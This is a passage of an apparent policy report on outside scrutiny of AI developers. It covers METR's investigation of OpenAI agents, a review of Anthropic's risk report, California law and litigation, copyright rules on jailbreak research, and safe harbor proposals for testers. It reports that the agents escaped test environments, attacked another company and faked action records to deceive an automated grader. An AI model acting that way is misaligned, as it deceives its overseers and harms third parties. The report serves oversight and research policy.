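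Most outside researchers also can't test a model that a developer releases only to chosen partners. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to use for defense. Other researchers could read what Anthropic published about the model but couldn't query it to check those claims. Partners could, but Anthropic had chosen them, and a company that wants to keep its access has a reason to be careful about what it publishes. The release of Fable 5 in June let the public test a related model, though only behind its classifiers, and the government soon forced it offline for more than two weeks.

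Restricting a dangerous model can still be the right decision, and giving every researcher an unguarded version of Mythos would defeat the purpose. A developer could allow some outside testing at less risk by letting a few independent groups test the restricted version on secure computers and publish their conclusions without the developer's approval.

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, raised the problem of internal safeguards at a briefing in Washington. Chan said that models inside the companies have often not gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, October 2, 2026). He also suggested that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model. He did not connect missing safeguards to a specific case, and called them only "potentially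 a factor" in recent incidents. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that they had switched off safeguards in their own incidents.

Manning said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks and modify their reasoning transcripts. METR's findings differ somewhat. It found faked records of actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all apparently small trials. The agents showed little sign of trying to alter their written reasoning, and they aimed to deceive the automated grader rather than people. This is less alarming than an effort to escape human oversight, but an agent that can fake records to deceive a grader could also fake them for other purposes.

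Chan and Manning also work with senior people at AI companies. OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic cofounder are among the coauthors of a paper they published the day before the briefing, on AI that speeds up its own development. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that agents had again escaped a test environment, and it had paused training for the second time in three months.

### What METR could see at OpenAI

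METR's investigation had much more direct access to the evidence than any product test could. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, matched them with the messages on the board, and interviewed nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

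The researchers could check some of this material themselves. They traced 100 random messages back to their source and found that agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant ones. They also estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. These checks are good evidence that OpenAI gave them most of the records for the period they studied.

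But OpenAI set the limits of that period. The agreement covered June 26 to July 13, and nearly all of the data came from the last week. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the company's response and how training had produced the behavior. The investigators could not query the research model, which OpenAI had closed off even to its own staff. OpenAI did its own study of the training and reported that during one run the model had increasingly probed its environment for ways around obstacles and sometimes earned rewards for doing so, but outsiders have not confirmed this.

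The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the analysis. METR found that these copies made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. It did not catch any of them lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. A model from another company would have been a safer choice for at least some of this work, although it could also have had flaws.

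OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from the published findings. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, none of the removed material was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting decisions.

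On the forum LessWrong, several commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to the limits OpenAI had set. One rejected the word "independent" because METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill, and wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The criticism of the arrangement is fair, but the findings include details that embarrass OpenAI, and the public would know less if METR had refused the terms.

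METR wants such investigations to become routine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes its proposal that companies log every incident of this kind and examine the most serious in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct these examinations or at least review them. A log would help show whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, which METR could not determine in its six days at OpenAI.

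### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR has also tested a company's conclusion about its own models. In August, Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic let it see material missing from the public version of the report.

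METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. It thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would prevent one. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

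This is weak reassurance about the future. If the risk is low because the model's ability is limited, the conclusion could stop holding with the next model, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay as good as they are now.

Some of the withheld examples also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would have been too optimistic, and could not have corrected the mistake by testing Claude, because the monitoring runs inside the company. The public still can't judge the examples, but it now knows that METR, which had access to them, found them worrying. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing METR evidence that reflected badly on the company.

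### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they report to the office. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outside researchers don't get to read them.

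Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
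- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to elicit such deception

The Hugging Face attack doesn't clearly fit any category on this list. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and SB 53 reserves "catastrophic" for risks on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth category is the closest. ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. But METR found that the agents were mostly trying to deceive an automated grader, and lawyers could dispute whether that counts as deceiving the developer. Whether an attack by hundreds of agents on another company is reportable should not depend on that dispute.

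The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The report they submit to the EU's AI Office must describe how they use the model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

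These duties mainly concern models that reach the European market, and the AI Act exempts research and testing done before then. They might therefore not cover a prototype that a company never intends to release. Regulators have a stronger argument for treating the July attack as reportable because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product. The Code also requires these reports to go to officials rather than to the public.

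### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack under state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company puts safeguards in its public models but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while training and experimenting, and it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

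Xinhua reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI told the state about more than 80 cases of agents getting out of its control in tests, but had made only 27 of them public. If that is true, outsiders had heard of about a third of the cases at most. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, describes the 80 as escapes from containment. Such escapes could be as minor as a harmless request to a forbidden website or as serious as another attack on a company, and the total doesn't show how many were serious.

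Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30. A state can demand records that a company would not show METR, and can penalize the company for refusing. But CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that California accuses OpenAI in the suit of stonewalling state investigations. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, which would be trivial for OpenAI unless the court counted a great many violations.

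OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. It also cited its published reports and stronger safeguards as evidence of openness. The incidents at Anthropic support the first point, but they aren't evidence against the charge that OpenAI misled the public. The court has not yet ruled on any of these claims.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

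Subpoenas and investigations work better when someone inside a company can tell outsiders what to ask for. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI says an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

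The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company has legitimate secrets, and an employee who supports outside review can still mishandle them. But the dismissals could affect later investigations even if OpenAI's account is accurate. METR questioned employees to learn how OpenAI had assembled its data, and said their openness helped its work. Employees who think they could be fired for saying the wrong thing to an evaluator may answer more narrowly, and the evaluator may have no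 way to notice what they leave out.

Under SB 53, a developer may not punish employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act, but not reports to outside evaluators. An employee who believed that OpenAI was giving METR incomplete records might therefore be protected when telling the attorney general, but not when telling METR.

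## The 2024 request for a copyright exemption and the legal risks testers run

An outsider who tests a released model may break the company's terms of service and possibly the law. In 2024, researchers and security groups asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption that would remove one of these legal risks. The Office refused, mainly because it thought the relevant law did not apply to what they were doing.

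### What section 1201 forbids

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, prohibits circumventing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Software is also a copyrighted work, so the ban applies to much more than films. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) explains that the owner of an MRI scanner can break the law by getting past a digital lock just to repair the machine.

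Two definitions determine whether the ban covers AI testing. Circumventing a measure means avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing it, including by decrypting a work, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure "effectively controls access" if, in its ordinary operation, it requires people to apply information, a process or a treatment to reach the work. A login page that requires a password clearly qualifies.

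A copyright owner can sue for $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention. If a court counted every jailbreak attempt as a separate act, researchers could owe $200,000 to $2.5 million for a study with 1,000 attempts.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on bypassing digital access controls, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. According to the final rule published by the U.S. Copyright Office (2024), supporters must show that the ban probably harms lawful uses of a class of works, or will do so in the next three years. An exemption for good-faith security research already existed, but researchers doubted that it covered tests for problems such as racial bias.

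### Who asked for what, and who objected

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) traces the request to a petition from one person, Jonathan Weiss, who wanted to study bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, the industry group Hacking Policy Council, and OpenPolicy then asked for a much broader exemption that would cover research on other harmful outputs, including sexual imagery and copyright infringement. The Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy also wanted it to cover AI that isn't generative. A group of academics joined them and suggested the term "trustworthiness research" for all of this work.

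In an August letter written with the academics, the Hacking Policy Council (2024) argued that a lack of legal protection was likely to deter research. It cited as evidence the many signatures on an open letter about the problem.

The exemption also had support in government. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner both wrote to the Copyright Office. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) says both endorsed an exemption. The Office describes the letters more cautiously, as stressing the value of research into AI safety and trustworthiness. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that the Office must consult, supported an exemption outright.

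The opponents listed by the Copyright Office were an app developers' association, a coalition of entertainment groups, and the two bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. None was an AI developer. The licensing bodies worried that an exemption for "AI systems" would let people break the locks on disc players, because manufacturers were adding AI to the players. The opponents also argued that the supporters had not identified any access control they needed to circumvent, and that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which the Office has no power to change.

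### Why the Office said no

The Office accepted that the research was valuable and probably lawful under copyright law. It narrowed the request to generative AI that companies offer as an online service, because nobody had shown that section 1201 was hindering research on downloadable models. Then it considered three barriers the supporters had described.

| Barrier | What researchers do | Why the Office thought section 1201 did not apply |
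|---|---|---|
| Account requirements and bans | Open new accounts | Most district courts have held that using valid login details is not circumvention, even without permission |
| Rate limits | Slow down, or connect from other internet addresses | The limits require users to hold back, not to supply information, and slowing down complies with them |
| Filters, hidden instructions and trained refusals | Use jailbreaks | Countless ordinary prompts get through, and the system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt |

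Breaking into the login system itself could still violate section 1201, but nobody had proposed that.

The Office also doubted that an exemption would help. A company can close a researcher's account whether or not section 1201 applies, and an academic paper that the supporters cited made the same point about legal protection in general. The Office thought an exemption could also do harm by implying that any testing outside the exemption's terms was illegal.

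NTIA agreed with the Office about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one use of jailbreaks. Some researchers use them to make a model reveal its system prompt, which its developer trained it not to disclose, and NTIA considered this circumvention. This is a stronger example than an ordinary jailbreak because the tester obtains a text that the company wrote and tried to keep secret, rather than a new answer from the model. The Office replied only that the jailbreaks described to it were unlikely to qualify as circumvention.

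NTIA also asked the Office to interpret the existing security exemption as covering some trustworthiness research. The Office declined, partly because nobody had formally asked to expand that exemption. The exemption also requires testers to have lawfully acquired the device or have its owner's permission, so it would have been of little use to people testing a company's servers against its wishes. The Register added that she would have "significant reservations" about any exemption for such testing, because of the risk of abuse and the cost to companies of answering large numbers of requests.

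The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) announced on October 25 that the Librarian had adopted the Register's advice in full.

### Why some called it a partial win

The news service Law360 reported the decision as a defeat, under the headline *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy saw "cause to celebrate", because the Office had explained in writing that jailbreaking, opening new accounts and getting around rate limits do not by themselves violate section 1201. If a company threatens a tester under that section, the tester can now cite the government's own analysis. Harley Geiger, who co-wrote the Center's article, had represented the Hacking Policy Council at the hearings, so he had some interest in presenting the result as a success.

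The Office's analysis is useful, but it protects testers less than an exemption would. The Office said only that section 1201 was unlikely to apply to the conduct described to it, and a court can disagree. Someone who breaks encryption to study bias in an AI product could still be liable. The center also points out that the decision does not change other anti-hacking laws.

### The next round

The next triennial round began on June 9, 2026. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, petitions for new exemptions were due on August 24, and on October 28 the Office grouped the proposals it would consider into ten classes. Supporters' first comments are due on December 7, opponents' comments on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. The resulting exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

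It is unclear whether AI testing is among the ten classes. Gayed names only six, which cover captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair, and none concerns AI testing. The Office intends to renew the existing exemption for good-faith security research, which might help a tester who has permission to examine a system and needs to get past a real access control.

### One tester, several legal risks

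Suppose a university researcher in the United States opens three accounts with an AI company under different names. The company's terms forbid extra accounts and attempts to bypass safeguards. She finds a jailbreak, reports it to the company, and later publishes a general description.

| Risk | Assessment | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Established, though large damages are remote | The company, in a civil court |
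| Account suspension | Established | The company, without going to court |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Prosecution is remote; a civil claim is arguable if she returns after a ban | Federal prosecutors or the company |
| State computer crime laws | Arguable | State prosecutors, and in some states the company |
| Section 1201 | Remote | The copyright owner, or prosecutors if she acted for profit |

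The company could sue this researcher for **breach of contract**. A user who clicks to accept the terms normally forms a contract, and she has broken it, even if her intentions were good. The company would usually have to prove a financial loss to win substantial damages, and her requests probably cost it very little. It could also ask a court to order her to stop.

Businesses that collect data on a large scale face a bigger risk. In 2022, a federal court found that the analytics company hiQ Labs had broken LinkedIn's terms by scraping and using fake accounts, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment. A company would find it harder to recover losses caused by a researcher's embarrassing published findings. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research on hate speech. He concluded that X wanted to punish the group for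 its criticism, and X appealed.

The company can close all three of the tester's accounts. The Hacking Policy Council told the Copyright Office that bans can extend to a researcher's email address, internet address and credit card, and that the researcher may have no way to appeal. Losing access could hurt her more than a lawsuit if her other research depends on the same model.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorized access. For years, courts disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms of service violated the act. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fictitious profiles on job websites to test for discrimination, and feared prosecution. A federal district court in Washington, DC, held that breaking the sites' terms in this way would not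 be a crime under the act. The AI tester did something similar, but other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a license plate for money, which department policy forbade. The Court ruled 6 to 3 that he had not exceeded authorized access, because he was entitled to use that database. Under the Court's "gates-up-or-down" test, liability depends on whether the user may access that part of the computer, not on the user's purpose. A tester who is allowed to use a chatbot therefore has a good argument that she does not exceed authorized access by sending it prompts. However, the Court left open whether a contract or policy can limit access for this test, or only technology can.

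A ban could weaken the researcher's position under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking a site's terms is not enough for liability, but that a company violated the act when it kept using Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. If the AI company sends the researcher such a letter and she then opens a fourth account, it could argue that she no longer has authorization. The Copyright Office's view that new accounts don't violate section 1201 wouldn't help her, because liability under the act depends on whether she had permission, not on whether she circumvented a technical measure.

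Prosecution is unlikely in any case, because the Justice Department told its prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. This means testing that aims to find or fix a security flaw, is designed to avoid harm, and serves mainly to make products safer. Under the same policy, breaking a website's terms is not enough by itself to justify charges. The policy does not protect someone who finds a flaw and uses it for extortion.

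A jailbreak that produces working malware looks like a security flaw, but one that produces racist text may not. The researcher would probably avoid federal charges in both cases, because the Justice Department's policy is not to prosecute people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act just for breaking a company's terms of service. But the policy is only guidance to federal prosecutors, and the department can change it. Companies can also still sue under the act, although they usually have to show losses of at least $5,000 in a year. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reported after the 2024 copyright decision that the department was considering how to protect people who disclose AI flaws.

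States have their own computer crime laws, and the federal policy doesn't bind their prosecutors. California's law covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and takes or uses data without permission, which as written is broader than the federal act. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), a federal appeals court read it more narrowly, holding that customers don't violate it when they take permitted data by a method that the company's terms forbid. This favors the tester, at least until the company bans her. Washington State's law is clearer because it excludes breaches of terms of service and "white hat" security research from its definition of unauthorized access. The researcher, the company and its servers may be in different states, so she may not know in advance which law a prosecutor would apply.

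Section 1201 separately bans distributing circumvention tools, and the exemptions granted every three years cannot lift that ban. If a court disagreed with the Copyright Office and treated jailbreaks as circumvention, publishing software that generates them could therefore be riskier than using it. Publishing a general description of a jailbreak is much safer. The studies the Office reviewed often withheld or shortened the harmful answers, which makes it harder to claim that publication helped criminals.

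### Content that is illegal to produce

For most harmful content, the tester's legal risk comes from how she got the answer. Child sexual abuse material is different because producing or possessing it is a crime, whatever the purpose. Nobody should test a safeguard by trying to generate it. A tester cannot be sure beforehand that the system will refuse every request, and a single failure could leave her with an illegal image.

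US federal child pornography law covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real child. People who possess fewer than three images and promptly destroy or report them have a narrow defense, but that defense doesn't extend to anyone who produces them. The law's definition excludes text, though text can violate obscenity law.

In November 2025, the UK government proposed amending its Crime and Policing Bill to give authorized testers a legal defense. Ministers would authorize AI developers and child protection groups such as the Internet Watch Foundation to check, under strict conditions, whether models can produce child sexual abuse material. The defense would protect independent researchers only if ministers had authorized them. US federal law had no equivalent at the time, so even developers faced legal risk if they tested their own models thoroughly.

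This leaves a gap in outside testing that better methods can't close. An independent researcher can show that a chatbot gives dangerous answers about explosives, but cannot lawfully run the same kind of test here. The public has to rely on developers, the police and authorized groups to find out how well these safeguards work.

### Documented retaliation and reported fear

The U.S. Copyright Office found that the evidence from the exemption's supporters documented two cases of companies suspending AI testers. In one, researchers comparing jailbreaks across several chatbots lost access to Baidu's Ernie after repeated failed attempts. They left Ernie out of their main study and ran only a small experiment on it.

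In the other case, the film artist Reid Southen reported that the image generator Midjourney was reproducing material that looked like copyrighted films. Midjourney banned him and changed its terms to threaten penalties, including legal action, against people who use the service to try to violate copyright. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project. Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees.

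A third example comes from GAO's covert tests in 2026, in which one company suspended an account that investigators had used, though only after testing had ended. Unlike Midjourney, the company could not have known that the user was a tester. A good safeguard should lead to a ban in that situation, so the suspension is not evidence of retaliation. The Baidu suspension may also have been routine enforcement. Southen's case is the strongest evidence of retaliation because the bans followed his public report.

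The evidence of legal threats is even weaker. Midjourney's new terms did not name Southen or mention section 1201. OpenAI accused *The New York Times* of hacking its products to obtain evidence, but it did so in defending itself against the newspaper's copyright suit, and the Office saw no clear link to section 1201. The supporters identified no lawsuit against a good-faith AI tester and no project that a researcher had abandoned because of section 1201. The Office also noted many published studies that had tested jailbreaks on ChatGPT and other commercial models without reported trouble.

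Reports of fear are much more common. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a March 2024 open letter asking companies for a safe harbor, a promise not to punish good-faith testing. The signatures show that many people consider the risk serious, but not how often companies punish good-faith testers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) says that companies often block safety research with restrictive terms or by suspending people who report flaws, but its summary names no cases. The people who wrote it also led the safe harbor campaign.

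The Office was right to ask for examples before changing the law, but examples of abandoned research are hard to find because a researcher who drops a project after reading the terms of service has nothing to publish. Researchers who go ahead without trouble can write papers, so published studies probably make testing look safer than it is.

Klyman and colleagues add that much of the published work comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies they assess. Researchers without those connections may be less willing to take the risk. A survey could measure the effect by asking a random sample of AI researchers which projects they had dropped in the past three years and why. The questions should cover bans, contract claims and criminal law separately, because a new exemption to section 1201 would not help someone whose main worry is losing an account.

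## Safe harbor promises to researchers and what they would change

Companies could remove much of this risk without a change in the law by promising not to punish people who test their models in good faith. The open letter of March 2024 asked them to do so. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), released with the letter, proposes that companies promise researchers a legal safe harbor against lawsuits and a technical safe harbor against account suspensions. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney had banned, is one of the paper's 23 authors.

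### What each side would promise

Under the legal safe harbor, a company would not sue or threaten anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. It would treat the testing as authorized under anti-hacking law, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith.

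A company can't make promises on behalf of prosecutors, although its written permission would make a charge of unauthorized access harder to prove. Longpre and colleagues suggest that governments protect testers from criminal charges separately, by statute or a policy statement.

The technical safe harbor is a company's promise to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize researchers' accounts. The company would offer an access program with independent review of research proposals, hear appeals against suspensions, and reinstate unfairly penalized accounts. It could not limit research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests. The draft does not require a company to turn off its filters, which must stay on for its safeguards to be tested.

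Both promises would cover any behavior of the AI system, including outputs that the company's usage policy forbids. In return, researchers would test only the systems the company lists, avoid disrupting the service or harming its users, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A researcher who came across other people's private data would have to stop, report it and delete all copies.

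### Who decides what counts as good faith

In 2024, Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider the most important condition of a legal safe harbor to be that companies give up this discretion, since a company embarrassed by a finding is a poor judge of the researcher's good faith. Under their proposal, researchers would have to be able to justify their work afterward, in court if necessary.

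Courts are too slow to settle disputes over accounts, so the paper suggests that universities and nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, issue them API keys, and take responsibility for any misuse of those keys. Meta already uses the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. A company might choose only a few friendly institutions, so Longpre and colleagues want the National AI Research Resource, a US program that shares computing and data with researchers, to help select the institutions.

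Researchers could register their plans with the company, giving their API key, institution, topics and dates. If monitoring flagged an unregistered account, the company could suspend it as usual. Before suspending a registered one, it would check whether the institution is recognized, whether the violations fit the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. Ideally, an independent reviewer would hear any appeal within about 30 days.

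This arrangement favors researchers with institutional affiliations. Southen was working outside any university and might not have qualified. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes protecting researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the company's rules for testers, a standard that depends less on affiliation.

### Company policies in 2024

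Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies:

| Company | Protection for testers | Explained how it enforces its rules | Appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and "academic model safety research" | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its sole discretion | Yes | None found |
| Meta | Security and privacy research only, at its sole discretion | Little or no detail | None found |
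| Cohere | Allowed adversarial testing if testers reported harmful outputs, but made no explicit legal promise | Little or no detail | None found |
| Google | None found | Little or no detail | None found |
| Inflection | None found | Little or no detail | Yes |
| Midjourney | None found | Little or no detail | Yes |

OpenAI added model safety research to its safe harbor policy after reading an early draft of the paper, which shows that a company can change such a policy quickly. Midjourney banned Southen repeatedly even though it had an appeals process, so an appeals process alone may not protect researchers.

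The researchers also knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection during public interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't check whether the suspensions were retaliation or routine enforcement.

### Where the policies stand in 2026

The terms of service have changed little. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibit abuse of the platform, which often includes breaching guardrails or getting around a ban. The paper concludes that the terms would prohibit research on breaking guardrails, whatever its purpose. It proposes a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight.

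Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) promises not to sue people who, in the company's "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow it. The policy covers ordinary security flaws and excludes adversarial testing of models. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email, but a researcher may report one without any promise that covers the testing that found it. Anthropic kept the same legal promise in its May 2026 bounty terms. The company says it will generally presume good faith in people who follow its guidelines, but neither document promises anything about account suspensions.

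The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares bug bounties at nine companies, using evidence up to June 3. Google's AI program pays up to $20,000 and lets researchers decide when to publish, though it expects advance notice. Meta's program covers privacy and security flaws, and its legal protection applies only to researchers who fully comply with its terms. xAI's program excludes model behavior and AI safety. The institute found no public program at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

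Some companies instead choose who may test their models. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers, whom the company vets and assigns to projects. Some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Longpre and colleagues complain that companies' research access programs often don't tell applicants they were rejected, and that knowing someone at the company seems to help. Such programs can give a few people useful access, but they don't protect researchers who aren't admitted.

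### HackerOne's framework

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if a third party brings a claim. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide to the framework, says that the protected work includes probing a model's behavior and bypassing its safety measures. That goes beyond Anthropic's policy, which protects only research on ordinary security flaws.

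HackerOne also says that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and may not withdraw protection retroactively. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should refer to best practices and standards. But the guide doesn't name an independent person to settle disputes, so a serious one could still end in court.

The framework binds only companies that adopt it, and only for systems they own or control. Someone who tests Claude inside another company's coding product might need a promise from both companies. Adoption also doesn't change which systems a bounty program covers, so a company could advertise the safe harbor and leave its newest model out. HackerOne's descriptions don't mention a commitment to keep accounts open. An exemption from the terms of service might help a researcher contest a ban, but it isn't the technical safe harbor requested in the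 2024 letter.

HackerOne named no AI developer as an adopter of its AI safe harbor in the announcement or guide. The announcement lists Anthropic as a customer, but the AI safe harbor field is blank in the May 2026 record of Anthropic's public bounty program. Companies have to select the AI safe harbor themselves, which may slow adoption, whereas HackerOne turns on its older promise for ordinary security research, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, by default in new programs.

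### Protection in European and US rules

The European Union's Code of Practice comes close to providing both safe harbors. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give independent external evaluators free access to their models after release. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing the models or publishing the findings. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse private data or endanger public safety, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

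The promise appears to cover evaluators whom a company accepts under its published criteria, so a researcher with only an ordinary account may not benefit. The same is true of another provision that the Future of Life Institute cites, in which companies agree not to store or analyze evaluators' tests without permission. The Code mentions bug bounties only as one example of how to monitor a released model.

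US rules offer outside testers less. In June 2024, Klyman and colleagues noted that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research. The Future of Life Institute lists provisions in California, New York and Illinois that require large developers to summarize how much third-party evaluators were involved before a release. A developer could comply by reporting that nobody outside the company had tested the model. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would protect employees and contractors but not independent testers.

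### How a report would reach the affected companies

Protecting researchers does little good if their findings never reach the companies that could fix the flaw. One jailbreak may work on models from several developers, and Anthropic asks people who find such a jailbreak to report it to each company separately. In their FLARE-AI study of twelve reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues found that forms had between 7 and 53 fields and that only three systems accepted anonymous reports. They also found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors whose models might have the same weakness.

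FLARE-AI would replace the separate forms with one. The reporter first indicates whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities and accepts no submission, because even sending evidence may be illegal. For other flaws, it asks further questions based on those answers, and only six fields are compulsory.

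The system then produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients based on the models affected. The reporter can download the report and handle it privately, or have the system send it to chosen developers, security agencies and incident databases. If a technique worked on both Grok and Gemini, for example, SpaceXAI and Google could receive the same report at the same time.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop FLARE-AI, and several organizations have committed to connecting their systems to it. Receiving a report doesn't oblige a company to fix the flaw or keep the reporter's account open. Longpre and colleagues warn that collecting unfixed flaws in one place would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by not storing reports centrally, but each additional recipient could also leak the details. The researchers have not yet measured whether the system leads to more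 reports or faster repairs.

Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes a related proposal for a public clearinghouse of known flaws and developers' efforts to address them. It would let outsiders see which companies had been warned about a flaw and done nothing, which they can't see when reports are delivered privately.

### Objections to a safe harbor

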